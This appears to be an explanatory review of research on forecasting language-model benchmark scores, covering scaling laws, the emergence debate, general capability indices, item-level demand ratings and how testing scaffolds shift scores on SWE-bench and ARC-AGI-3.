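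Training data affect task scores even when compute is equal. In *Capability Salience Vector*, Ge, Xing and colleagues (2025) trained two series of models with the same architecture, using the same sources of text in different proportions. At the same compute, the two series scored differently on HellaSwag and on BBH, a set of reasoning problems. To account for such differences, the researchers weighted each word in the common text, when calculating the loss, by how much it helps to predict a given ability. With these weights, they predicted larger models' scores on six benchmarks with mean squared errors on the order of 0.001, or typical misses of a few percentage points. But learning the weights requires benchmark scores from many existing models.

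Lourie and colleagues also compared the 46-task data with a second project that had run ten of the same tasks on its own models. CommonsenseQA scores were nonmonotonic in the first project but followed a clean trend in the second, where the questions had more answer options. Scores on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, improved in the first project and showed no trend in the second, but only because the second project's models covered too narrow a range of loss. Lourie and colleagues left out the SIQA benchmark because a version of the testing software contained wrong answer keys.

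Some of the irregularity comes from the tests and would disappear with better ones. Lourie and colleagues make the same point. They describe downstream scaling laws (curves that predict task scores) as unreliable "under current practice" and compare them to neural network training, which was once notoriously difficult and later became routine. The data also stop at models with 6.9 billion parameters. Tasks that looked trendless at that size may have become regular in larger models, but a forecaster could not have determined that from these runs.

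### The dispute over emergence

Breakthrough scaling is the most disputed pattern. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and concluded that nobody could predict such an ability simply by extrapolating from the smaller models. In practice, researchers look for a score that stays at chance up to some scale and then rises well above chance.

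Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of these jumps come from the choice of metric. In their simplest case, a task requires an answer several tokens long (a token is a word or piece of a word) and gives no credit for a partly correct answer. If the average loss per token is L, the model gets a typical token right with probability e^(−L) and all ℓ tokens right with probability of about e^(−ℓL). The formula of Gadre and colleagues reduces to this when ε and k are both 1 and γ is ℓ. Suppose each tenfold increase in compute halves the loss and the answer has ten tokens.

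| Compute | Loss per token | One token right (%) | All ten right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 0.8 | 45 | 0.03 |
| 10× | 0.4 | 67 | 2 |
| 100× | 0.2 | 82 | 14 |
| 1,000× | 0.1 | 90 | 37 |
| 10,000× | 0.05 | 95 | 61 |

The loss falls in a perfectly regular pattern, yet on a test of 100 items the smallest model would almost certainly score zero, and the ability would seem to appear around the third row. A forecaster who knew the loss and the answer length could have calculated the last column in advance. According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replotted published results with continuous metrics and found mostly smooth curves, though they accepted that some real discontinuities could exist.

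Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, tested this explanation on MMLU and C-Eval, a similar exam in Chinese. At many points in training, they measured the models' accuracy, the probability they gave to the correct choice, and their Brier score. All three measures began to improve only when the training loss fell below a certain value, so using continuous measures did not remove the threshold. They proposed defining an emergent ability by loss instead of model size, as one that models with higher loss lack and models with lower loss have.

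This is good evidence against the view that any continuous metric will smooth out a jump. It is weaker evidence that nothing changes smoothly below the threshold, because none of the three measures is the log-probability of the right answer, which Schaeffer and colleagues later found to track compute most closely. Their 2024 result also complicates the 2023 argument, since the Brier score is continuous but tracks compute much less closely, which shows that a smooth metric can still be hard to predict. A loss threshold would be very useful for forecasting, because loss is easy to forecast, but nobody can know where the threshold is until someone has seen a model cross it.

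Some jumps also remain when the metric is changed. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the 2023 analysis, 8% of the datasets with the sharpest breakthroughs in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, stayed abrupt. The paper offers an explanation that neither side had considered. A model's performance also depends on a random seed, which sets its starting parameters and the order of its training data, but researchers normally train only one model of each size. Zhao and colleagues trained 200 small models of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, changing only the seed, then tested them on 40-digit numbers.

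At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, those that could do the longer sums and those that could not. The share of models scoring above 20% rose gradually with size, but the most common score jumped at one point. Training a single model of each size could therefore have shown either a sudden breakthrough or steady improvement, depending on the seeds. The models still formed two groups when measured by their worst loss on any token, which is continuous. There was also a real threshold in the number of layers. One-layer models never managed the longer sums, however wide they were, and successes appeared abruptly at three layers, but at a much smaller size than the one at which most models succeeded.

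The same thing happened with a language model of about 500 million parameters. Zhao and colleagues randomly reset its last attention layer and output layer 80 times, and retrained it each time on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. When 5% of the mixture was MMLU, most versions scored near zero because they did not answer in the required format. At 10%, one group stayed near zero while another scored at least 25%, the level of guessing. Above 20%, all versions scored around the guessing level or higher. At 10%, the loss on MMLU answers also split into two groups, while the distribution of general training loss had a single smooth peak.

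These models are small, and resetting the top of an existing model only approximates training 80 new ones. The MMLU jump is mostly from unusable answers to guessing, so it reflects the test's format more than the models' knowledge. Still, the explanation fits well with the hundred thresholds in the previous section, with training runs in place of tasks. As a run's chance of success rises from 30% to 50%, the average score over many runs rises smoothly, but a developer who can afford only one run gets either a success or a failure. A forecast for that run should give the probability of success and the expected score if it succeeds.

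The suddenness of emergence is still contested, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes. *Evidence of Phase Transitions* reports that several continuous measures of a small model's output, including word length and vocabulary, changed abruptly at the same time. Part of the disagreement is over the definition of emergence. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, asks whether an ability still counts as emergent if it jumps on a right-or-wrong metric but rises steadily on a finer one. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) argues that a metric's smoothness matters less than whether it reflects actual mastery of the task. Forecasters don't need to settle the definition, because what they need to predict depends on how the forecast will be used. Someone who wants to know when a model will write working programs needs to predict the share of its programs that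 work. A smooth rise in the probability of each token helps only if there is a reliable way to convert that probability into the share of working programs.

### Forecasts from small runs in 2026

Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, try to learn more from experiments that use little compute. They look for a quantity that is as smooth as loss but specific to a task. They give a model a worked solution by an expert (a person or a stronger model) and record how well the model predicts each token. A model that cannot solve a problem may still assign high probability to the crucial steps when it reads them. The researchers combine ten ways of measuring agreement with eight ways of weighting the tokens to get 80 candidate measures, then pick one for each benchmark using only early results.

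They tried this on the training run of OLMo-3-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They used versions saved during the first 80,000 steps to predict its accuracy after 1.4 million steps, about 18 times as many. For comparison, they also predicted accuracy from loss and from compute alone. The errors are in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Expert-solution measure | Loss | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
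| HellaSwag | 0.3 | 9.4 | 10.5 |
| BoolQ | 3.7 | 11.1 | 3.4 |
| SocialIQA | 1.6 | 1.1 | 2.5 |
| WinoGrande | 1.0 | 7.8 | 1.8 |
| ARC Challenge | 2.2 | 13.1 | 7.1 |
| ARC Easy | 4.9 | 0.1 | 3.6 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.4 | 2.3 | 12.9 |
| MMLU | 0.1 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| OpenBookQA | 6.9 | 8.6 | 0.0 |
| PIQA | 2.9 | 2.5 | 6.8 |
| Mean | 2.4 | 5.9 | 5.5 |

The new measure's forecasts for single benchmarks miss by an average of 2.4 points over an 18-fold horizon, which is impressive and less than half the average miss of either alternative. This suggests that specific tasks are hard to predict partly because forecasts rely on general quantities such as loss and compute. However, the new measure is the most accurate on only five of the ten benchmarks. Patel and colleagues call it comparable on the others, but on ARC Easy it misses by 4.9 points against 0.1 for loss, and on OpenBookQA by 6.9 against 0.0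 for compute. Each benchmark's error comes from a single forecast of one final score, so some of the very small errors are probably luck. There is also no comparison with a forecast that scores would not change.

The forecast concerns one model as it trains for longer, and Patel and colleagues say they have not shown the same regularity across models of different sizes. On hard reasoning benchmarks, they extrapolated only their own measure, not accuracy, over a roughly fourfold increase in compute, with an average error of 3% of the measure's range.

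Predicting which of two options will be better is easier than predicting a score. Patel and colleagues also predicted how 25 collections of training text would rank by the performance of a 1-billion-parameter model trained on each. Using tiny models, with about one hundred-thousandth of the larger model's compute, they put more than 85% of pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. They again measured performance as an average, here over ten benchmarks.

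In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho, Ullrich and Lotfi study how small training runs can be and still reveal a scaling law for loss. Other researchers had found scaling laws from models below about 100 million parameters unreliable. Lourie and colleagues attribute this to poor tuning of the hyperparameters, which are settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate. Small models are very sensitive to these settings. Among randomly chosen settings, 7.9% brought a model with 4 million parameters close to its best possible loss, compared with 28.1% for one with 134 million. When they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each model size, they found no usable law. With 64 combinations the law was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate.

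A scaling law fitted to models of 4 to 34 million parameters successfully predicted the loss of a model with 268 million, about eight times the size of the largest model in the fit. For still larger models, small differences between samples led to large differences between forecasts. Much of this instability comes from the difficulty of estimating the part of the loss that no amount of training can remove. The small models' losses are still far above that minimum, so they give very little information about its value.

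In one comparison of two network designs, the forecast for very large models depended on what the researchers assumed about the loss floor. They tested whether normalization layers, which keep the numbers inside a network within a stable range, work better before or after each processing block. Putting them before worked better at the sizes they trained. When the researchers fitted a separate floor for each design, they forecast that putting the layers after would eventually work better. When they assumed a common floor, they forecast that putting them before would stay ahead. They preferred the "before" design mainly because it did better at sizes near their data and was easier to tune.

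None of these forecasts gives a task score. The researchers assume that models with the same loss will have the same abilities as long as the training data stay the same, and on a few easy tasks their two designs did fall on a common curve. That is enough to choose between designs, because the one that needs less compute to reach a given loss also needs less to reach the corresponding abilities. To learn what those abilities are, a developer still has to train a model to that loss and test it.

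## Comparisons across published models: what one general score captures and misses

Developers have tested hundreds of models, and many of the scores are public. The models differ in data and training methods as well as size, so comparisons between them are less controlled than comparisons between runs from one laboratory. But they cover a much wider range of ability, and researchers can use their scores to check how well a model's results on some tests predict its result on another.

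### Three components behind eight benchmarks

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, collected public scores for about 100 models. Their main analysis covers 77 base models, which have not had the training that turns them into assistants. These models come from 21 families and have scores on eight benchmarks, including MMLU, HellaSwag, GSM8K (maths problems) and HumanEval (programming problems).

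Ruan and colleagues looked for patterns in the benchmark scores with principal component analysis. The first principal component is the weighted combination of scores that varies most from model to model. Each later component is the combination that varies most among those uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The first component accounts for nearly 80% of the variation in scores, and the top three for about 97%. The researchers interpret the first as general capability because it is a weighted average of all the benchmarks. The second emphasises mathematics and code, and the third mainly programming.

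Their theory links these components to compute and to task scores in two steps:

S = θ·log C + ν

score = σ(β·S + a)

Here C is training compute, S is the model's set of component values and σ is the sigmoid function. The constants θ and ν differ between families, so one developer may need ten times as much compute as another to reach the same S. The constants β and a belong to the task and are the same for every family. The first step fits well, since the first component rises in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of compute within each family, with an R² above 0.9. (R² is the share of the variation that a fitted curve accounts for.)

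Placing every model family on the same scale gives a forecaster many more points to fit. A single family may have only three to five models, too few to tell a steep curve from a jump. Ruan and colleagues tested four tasks that Wei and colleagues had listed as emergent: unscrambling words, answering questions in Persian, three-digit subtraction and two-digit multiplication. For the first two, they fitted curves to 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama-2-7B and tested them on 30 models trained with more. The scores followed smooth sigmoids, and they could often use models scoring only slightly above chance to predict where performance would rise sharply. Predictions from compute alone were much worse.

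This partly solves the problem of tasks A and B, whose scores looked identical until they began to rise. With dozens of models close together in ability, some will fall where the curve starts to rise and so provide information about its slope. But researchers already knew that scores on all four tasks rose sharply in larger models. For the two arithmetic tasks, the usual compute cutoff left so many models with near-perfect scores in the fit that prediction was trivial, so Ruan and colleagues lowered the cutoff to a quarter of its usual value. The test shows that extrapolation worked from that cutoff, but not how much lower the cutoff could have been.

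They also predicted scores on AgentBench and AgentBoard, two collections of tasks that a model has to complete over many steps. They held out the top 10% of models on each, which were GPT-4 and Claude-2 for AgentBench and only GPT-4 for AgentBoard. The predictions were accurate even though the models used in the fit performed much worse than the held-out ones. This is encouraging, but there are only three held-out results, and each is an average over many tasks.

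Ruan and colleagues predicted GPT-4's score as an agent from its own scores on simpler benchmarks. This can save the cost of running a difficult test, but it works only for a model that already exists. For a future model, a forecaster would first have to predict the general score S, either from compute within a known model family or from a trend over time. Any error in S would carry over into the prediction for every task.

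### One scale for models and benchmarks

Ho and colleagues use the simpler formula given earlier, σ(α(C − D)). Each model has one capability number, C, instead of three, and each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. They fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the 6,802 scores that a complete table would have.

The method fills these gaps by using models as links between benchmarks. If one model has taken both an old, easy benchmark and a new, hard one, its two scores are evidence of how much harder the new one is. The method can then place an older model tested only on the easy benchmark on the same scale as a newer model tested only on the hard one. Ho and colleagues left out models with three or fewer scores because they provide too few links.

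The scale's unit and zero point are arbitrary. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope leaves the predicted scores unchanged, as does adding the same number to every capability and difficulty. Ho and colleagues therefore fixed WinoGrande's slope at 1 and its difficulty at 0. On this scale, GPT-4's capability is 1.60 and GPT-5's is 2.65. The published Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same method, but Epoch AI rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

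The spacing between models' scores also depends on the assumed curve. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where going from 115 to 130 is not necessarily the same increase in intelligence as going from 85 to 100. A steady trend on the index therefore depends partly on the scale, though it can still be useful for prediction.

The average R² is 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40, which still leaves fairly large errors on individual benchmarks. The typical error is √(1 − R²) times the standard deviation of the scores. If the models' scores on a benchmark had a standard deviation of 20 points (an invented figure), the typical error would be 10.8 points at an R² of 0.71 and 8.7 points at 0.81. These R² values are for scores that Ho and colleagues used in the fit, so errors on new scores would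 probably be larger.

Some of the errors vary by developer. On SWE-bench Verified, the predicted score is too low for models like Claude Sonnet 4.5 and too high for models like Gemini 2.0 Flash. On GeoBench, which includes images as well as text, Gemini models do better than predicted and several Claude models do worse. Ho and colleagues see this as weak evidence that Anthropic focuses more on code and Google DeepMind more on tasks with images. If they are right, some of the error comes from developers' choices, and testing the models on more items would not remove it.

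The general score still predicts better than most single benchmarks. Ho and colleagues used it to predict METR's task time horizons, fitting on about 60% of the models and testing on the rest, and got an R² of 0.85. The same test gave 0.75 for GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and a median of 0.62 across the 18 benchmarks with enough data. SWE-bench Verified had a negative R², so its predictions were worse than guessing the average, even though METR also tests software work. FrontierMath had the highest R², 0.97, but from only about ten models.

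### Small errors in capability, large errors in scores

Suppose a benchmark has a slope of 5 and a forecaster underestimates a future model's capability by 0.2, roughly the gap between the first and tenth models in the ranking by Ho and colleagues. This small error makes the sigmoid's input too low by 5 × 0.2 = 1, so the model's actual odds of a right answer are about 2.7 times the forecast odds.

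| Predicted score (%) | Actual score (%) | Error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 10 | 23 | 13 |
| 50 | 73 | 23 |
| 90 | 96 | 6 |

The same error in general capability leads to an error of 3 points on a hard benchmark and 23 points on one of medium difficulty. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, it would move the score only from 50% to 55%. Low scores also look more predictable when errors are measured in points rather than in proportion. A forecaster who expects 2% and sees 5% is off by only 3 points, but the model succeeds more than twice as often as expected, which could matter a great deal if the task is dangerous.

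The steep part of the curve is also where a score gives the most information about capability. *A benchmark is a sensor* shows this with a toy model of the Epoch index, in which a score of 50% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath puts a model's index value at 161.6, give or take 0.75, while a score of 95% puts it at 176, give or take 4. So the benchmarks that best measure today's models are also the ones where an error in forecasting capability changes the predicted score the most.

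These calculations leave out uncertainty about a new benchmark's slope and difficulty, and the chance that the model is unusually good or bad at that kind of task.

### How much benchmarks really agree

Epoch AI compared how benchmarks rank models and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, a model that beats another on one benchmark will also beat it on a second about three times out of four. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

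Epoch AI warns that these correlations depend heavily on which models are compared. METR's time horizons cover models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, so its ranking has more room to differ from others.

A short calculation shows how strong this effect can be. Let each score be the sum of a general part, with variance G across models, and a part specific to the benchmark, with variance U. If the specific parts are unrelated, the correlation between two benchmarks is

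G/(G + U)

When the variance in scores from general capability (G) equals the variance specific to each benchmark (U), the correlation between two benchmarks is 0.5. If researchers add older and newer models that triple the spread of general capability, G becomes nine times as large and the correlation rises to 0.9. But U has not changed, so a forecaster who knows a model's general capability will still miss its score on each benchmark by as many points as before. Benchmarks can therefore correlate highly across six years of models even when general capability is a poor predictor of which of this month's releases will do better on a particular task.

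The range of models may also help explain why studies disagree about how much of the variation in scores a single component captures. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applied principal component analysis to newer data, using only benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. The first component accounted for about half of the variation, compared with nearly 80% in Ruan and colleagues' analysis. The two analyses also used different benchmarks, so the range of models is probably not the whole explanation.

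In Epoch AI's analysis, the second component was only slightly larger than random data would produce. It rises with performance on agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, and falls with performance on understanding video and solving very hard mathematics problems. A colleague recognised this pattern as a description of Anthropic's Claude models, hence the name. The five models with the highest values are all versions of Claude, and the five with the lowest are all from OpenAI. Ho and colleagues found the same specialisation in their errors, but the two analyses use nearly the same data, so neither independently confirms the other.

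Epoch AI offers two explanations for the dominance of the first component. In the "deep" explanation, a single underlying ability improves performance on many kinds of tasks. In the "contingent" explanation, models have many unrelated abilities, and developers improve them all at once because customers want them all. Both explanations would produce similar benchmark scores, but they should lead to different forecasts for specific tasks. If the deep explanation is right, performance should improve with general capability even on a task that no developer has worked on. If the contingent explanation is right, performance on that task depends on whether developers decide to work on it, so a forecaster would need to know their plans.

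Epoch AI takes the Claude pattern as a bit of evidence for the contingent explanation, since Anthropic's work on coding agents did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. That seems reasonable, but the second component is borderline, so it can't settle the question. As Epoch AI points out, a better test would be an unusual benchmark that no model had been trained for, but outsiders do not know what is in the training data.

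Researchers disagree on how many abilities to count. Ruan and colleagues cite one analysis that found that a single factor accounts for 85% of performance on two leaderboards, and another that found that three factors account for 82% of the variation on a third leaderboard. *ADELE technical blog* argues that such results conflict partly because the tests don't cover all the relevant abilities. Epoch AI now publishes separate scores for software engineering and mathematics alongside the general index.

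Adding dimensions can improve an index's predictions, but it also makes the index harder to fit and to forecast with. A version of the index built in 2026 gives each model four abilities, which correspond roughly to abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, work as an agent and older question-answering tests. It also includes groups of people, who fit poorly on a single scale because most people find abstract puzzles easy and graduate science questions nearly impossible, while many models show the opposite pattern. The four-ability version predicted left-out scores much better than a one-ability version. However, only 6% of the possible scores were available, and repeated fits produced different sets of abilities. To make the fits agree, the researchers had to assume that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything and that new releases in a model family tend to improve on old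 ones. Even then, four runs out of ten placed the human groups differently. A forecaster who uses such an index also has to extrapolate four trends instead of one.

### Does a task's last gain predict its next?

A simpler way to forecast performance on a specific task is to look at how much it has improved recently. In 2022, the forum post *Is AI Progress Impossible To Predict?* tested this with published results for three large models, Gopher, Chinchilla and PaLM. For each task, it compared the gain from a small model to a medium one with the gain from the medium model to a large one. If performance improves faster on easy tasks than on hard ones, the two gains should be correlated across tasks.

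Tasks that improved most between a small Gopher model and the 7-billion-parameter version did not tend to improve more or less than other tasks between that version and the 280-billion-parameter one. The result was the same for BIG-Bench tasks, for the subjects within MMLU, and for the step from Gopher to Chinchilla. For PaLM, the R² was 0.04, a correlation of about 0.2.

Several replies blamed noise, because many MMLU subjects have only about 100 questions. The post's author answered that noise should make the correlation between the two gains negative, not zero. If lucky answers raise the medium model's score, the first gain looks too large and the second too small.

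Some algebra helps to test this answer. Suppose that each task has a true gain g, which is the same at both steps and has variance v across tasks. Each measured score also includes unrelated noise with variance s. If e₁, e₂ and e₃ are the noise in the three scores, the measured gains, leaving aside the noise-free starting score, are

first gain = g + e₂ − e₁

second gain = g + e₃ − e₂

The gains share g, which contributes v to their covariance, and e₂, which contributes −s because it appears with opposite signs. Each gain has variance v + 2s. Their correlation is therefore

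(v − s)/(v + 2s)

| True variation compared with noise | Correlation of successive gains |
|---|---|
| v = 0 (only noise) | −0.5 |
| v = s | 0 |
| v = 4s | 0.5 |
| s = 0 (no noise) | 1 |

The author is right that pure noise does not give zero, but tasks can improve at steady rates and still give zero. When v equals s, each task improves at its own constant rate, and noise hides this completely. One reply made the same point, that there might be just enough signal to counteract the noise.

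The post dismisses this possibility because signal and noise would be unlikely to cancel exactly every time, but approximate cancellation is enough. The formula gives a correlation between −0.2 and 0.2 whenever v is between 0.5 and 1.75 times s. With about 60 tasks, a correlation that small is hard to distinguish from zero. The comparisons are also not independent, since several use the same Gopher models. One reply argued that a pair of models is a single observation however many tasks it includes.

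For Gopher on MMLU, there is a simpler explanation. Several replies noted that the models with up to 7 billion parameters scored close to chance, so differences between subjects in the first gain were probably almost all noise. The large differences in true gains came only at the second step. Suppose the noise in each score has a standard deviation of 5 points, about right for 100 questions, and the true gains at the second step have one of 15. If the first gain is all noise, the correlation is

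−25/√(50 × 275) ≈ −0.21

This correlation is close to zero because the first gain doesn't help predict the second, the same problem as with tasks A and B. The difference between the 400-million and 7-billion models was highly significant, but it was a difference in average performance, whereas the correlation depends on whether some tasks improved more than others.

Other replies pointed to S-shaped curves. In this example, three tasks follow the same noiseless sigmoid and differ only in difficulty. Each new model multiplies the odds of success by about 7.4.

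| Task | Small model (%) | Medium model (%) | Large model (%) | First gain | Second gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 2 | 12 | 50 | 10 | 38 |
| Medium | 12 | 50 | 88 | 38 | 38 |
| Easy | 50 | 88 | 98 | 38 | 10 |

The correlation between the gains is −0.5, even though anybody who knew the curve could predict every score. With other difficulties or wider gaps between models, the correlation could be positive or closer to zero. The author tried to correct for the curve's shape by converting the Gopher scores to log odds, which turns a sigmoid into a straight line, and still found no correlation. This counts against the simplest version of the objection, but the conversion doesn't correct for noise and amplifies it for scores near 0 or 100%.

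The post is good evidence against forecasting performance on a task from its last gain alone, at least between models as far apart in size as these. It is much weaker evidence that specific tasks are unpredictable in principle. With more test items and more closely spaced models, the same tasks might show regular curves, as Ruan and colleagues found for four of them.

### Predicting single items from what they require

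A general score gives the same prediction for every item in a benchmark, regardless of difficulty. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) point out that knowing a model solves 79.8% of the problems in a mathematics competition doesn't help anyone predict which ones it will fail. They try to improve on this with ADeLe, a method that rates what each item demands.

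The researchers wrote 18 scales for demands such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science and understanding other people's beliefs. A language model rates each test item from 0 to 5 or above on every scale. A puzzle about where a child will look for a marble that someone has moved might get a 4 for understanding beliefs but a 0 for quantitative reasoning. A further rating measures how hard the answer is to guess. They rated 16,108 items from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks and gave them to 15 models.

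A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. A model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales will probably fail an item with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, because the item requires a 4 on the second scale and the model has only a 2. For their main predictions, Zhou and colleagues trained a random forest for each model to estimate its chance of success from the 19 ratings.

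They measured predictive accuracy with the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen item the model got right has a higher predicted chance of success than a randomly chosen item it got wrong. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The simplest baseline predicts the model's average accuracy for every item, so it also scores 0.5. The other two baselines use the text of the question. One uses word embeddings, which represent the meanings of words as lists of numbers, and the other is LLaMA-3.1-8B, a language model given extra training for this task. The figures are averages over the 15 models, weighted toward the more accurate ones.

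| Items to predict | Average accuracy | Word embeddings | Trained LLaMA | Demand ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New items from familiar tasks | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Items from new tasks | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Items from new benchmarks | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.69 | 0.75 |

This is evidence that results on single items can be predicted. On familiar tasks, the demand ratings rank items no better than the trained language model does, but their rankings stay more accurate on new benchmarks. Their predicted chances of success are also more realistic, differing from the actual success rates on new benchmarks by about 4 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the trained language model.

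Microsoft's article *ADeLe* claims about 88% accuracy in predicting how models like GPT-4o perform on new tasks. This seems to overstate the result. The matching figure in the preprint is an AUROC of 0.88 for GPT-4o on familiar tasks, which falls to 0.85 on new ones, and AUROC is not the percentage of predictions that are correct. The baseline for such a percentage would also be higher than 50%, because GPT-4o answers 71% of the items correctly, so a forecaster who always predicted success would be right 71% of the time.

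The method did worse for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Its AUROC for OpenAI's o1 fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks, while its AUROC for GPT-4o fell only from 0.88 to 0.83. Zhou and colleagues think the main reasons are that their benchmarks don't cover enough combinations of demands and contain too few items hard enough to challenge the best models. If so, a broader set of items should help, but the benchmarks would need harder items each time models improved.

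In the supplement to the *Nature* version of their paper, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) contrast their method, ADeLe, with that of Ruan and colleagues. Ruan and colleagues' principal components depend on which models are in the sample and predict the total score on a benchmark, whereas ADeLe measures each model separately and predicts single items. But every random forest used for ADeLe's predictions was trained on thousands of other answers from the same model. A model that does not exist yet has no answers to train on, so a forecaster would first have to predict its abilities on 18 scales instead of one.

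## How the way a model is tested changes its score

When Pimpale and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet a simple set of tools, it fixed about 33% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified. The best public system built on the same model fixed 62.2%. So a forecaster who knew exactly how capable the model was could still have missed its score by about 29 points, because the score also depends on how the model is set up for the test (elicitation).

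### What the tester decides

A SWE-bench item consists of a code repository and a description of a fault in it. The model changes the code, and hidden tests check whether the repair works. The tester must first write a prompt. In the one described in Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, the tester tells the model not to modify the tests, because a model that sensibly renames a function may otherwise fail tests that use the old name.

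The tester also chooses the tools and the scaffold, which passes the model's commands to the tools, returns the results, and shortens the conversation when it becomes too long for the model to read. Pimpale and colleagues provided two command lines and a file editor, and their scaffold deleted the earliest messages, apart from the instructions. The best scaffolds for this benchmark do more, such as using separate prompts for finding the bug, writing test cases and trying again.

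The number of attempts also affects the score. If a model has a 30% chance of solving an item on each of five independent attempts, it has an 83% chance of solving it at least once, though the tester still needs a way to pick out the attempt that worked. Computing time limits how long each attempt can last. Pimpale and colleagues stopped each attempt after 50 messages or 2 million tokens. A forecaster who starts from the compute used in the main training run also has to allow for further training, which changes the model rather than the test.

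One way to include all this is to add a term e for elicitation to the formula for a benchmark score:

score = σ(α(C − D) + e)

Going from 33% to 62.2% multiplies the odds of success by 3.3, which raises e by 1.2. On a benchmark with a slope α of 2 (an invented value), the better scaffold would be equal to about 1.1 years of general progress at the rate Ho and colleagues estimated. To forecast a task score, we have to forecast both C and e, and e depends on the methods testers will be using at the time.

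Pimpale and colleagues dealt with this by making two forecasts, one for their own simple scaffold and one for the best public results. For January 2026, the two forecasts differ by 33 points on SWE-bench Verified but only 11 points (55% and 66%) on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks. They think the Cybench gap is smaller because far fewer people had tried to get good scores on it. If so, predicting the best public score on a benchmark requires predicting how many people will try to do well on it.

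### How far a scaffold moves a score

*Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) sorts entries on the SWE-bench leaderboard by model and scaffold. When a model appeared with at least two scaffolds, its best and worst scores typically differed by 15.6 points. When a scaffold appeared with at least two models, the typical difference was 12.0 points. The scaffold therefore seems to matter about as much as the model, at least among systems people submit to a leaderboard.

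Not all of that difference comes from the choice of scaffold. Five model-scaffold pairs appeared more than once, and their repeat scores typically differed by 5.4 points. One scaffold running Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 198, 277 and 314 of the 500 problems on different dates, probably because its developers kept changing it. The paper also models each score as a scaffold effect plus a model effect and gets an R² of 0.989. But the simple ranges are better evidence, because this model uses 16 adjustable numbers to fit 20 scores and would average an R² of about 0.79 on pure noise.

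Newer models show similar effects. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench, with a standard scaffold and 55.4% with Anthropic's Claude Code. Small tests can exaggerate the effect. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), changing one scaffold setting moved GPT-4o's score on simulated retail tasks by 26.7 points. That is a difference of four tasks out of 15, and the paper estimates the noise from a single trial at 13.3 points, or two tasks.

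*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) found that changing the scaffold can also change which tasks a model solves while leaving its total score much the same. A forecast of the total might therefore stay accurate after a scaffold change that makes forecasts for individual tasks unreliable.

The order of models may be easier to predict than their scores. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites Ndzomga's comparison of 33 scaffolds, in which predictions of scores got worse when the scaffold changed but the ranking stayed stable. However, *Agent Evaluation Reliability* found that how closely model rankings agree across scaffolds varies by benchmark. Its measure of agreement ranges from 0.15 on one web-browsing benchmark to 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, though the lower figure is very uncertain (95% interval: 0.004 to 0.577). Rankings are probably most stable when the models differ widely in ability,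 for the reason given earlier about correlations between benchmarks.

Changing the scaffold can also make older and newer scores incomparable. Epoch AI upgraded its SWE-bench Verified scaffold, test environment and token limits in February 2026, and scores improved significantly. It re-ran important models and removed the older results from its default graph. A forecaster who combined the old and new scores would have mistaken the effect of the upgrade for a jump in the models' ability.

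### One model, two scores on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that come without instructions. Scores depend partly on how many actions a model needs compared with people. In July 2026, OpenAI investigated why its GPT-5.6 Sol model did so badly on the games. Its report, *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), traces much of the problem to how the scaffold handled memory.

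The official scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time from a record of its moves and some brief notes. The scaffold also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced deletion with compaction, which summarises the conversation so that the model can continue from the summary. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much output as before.

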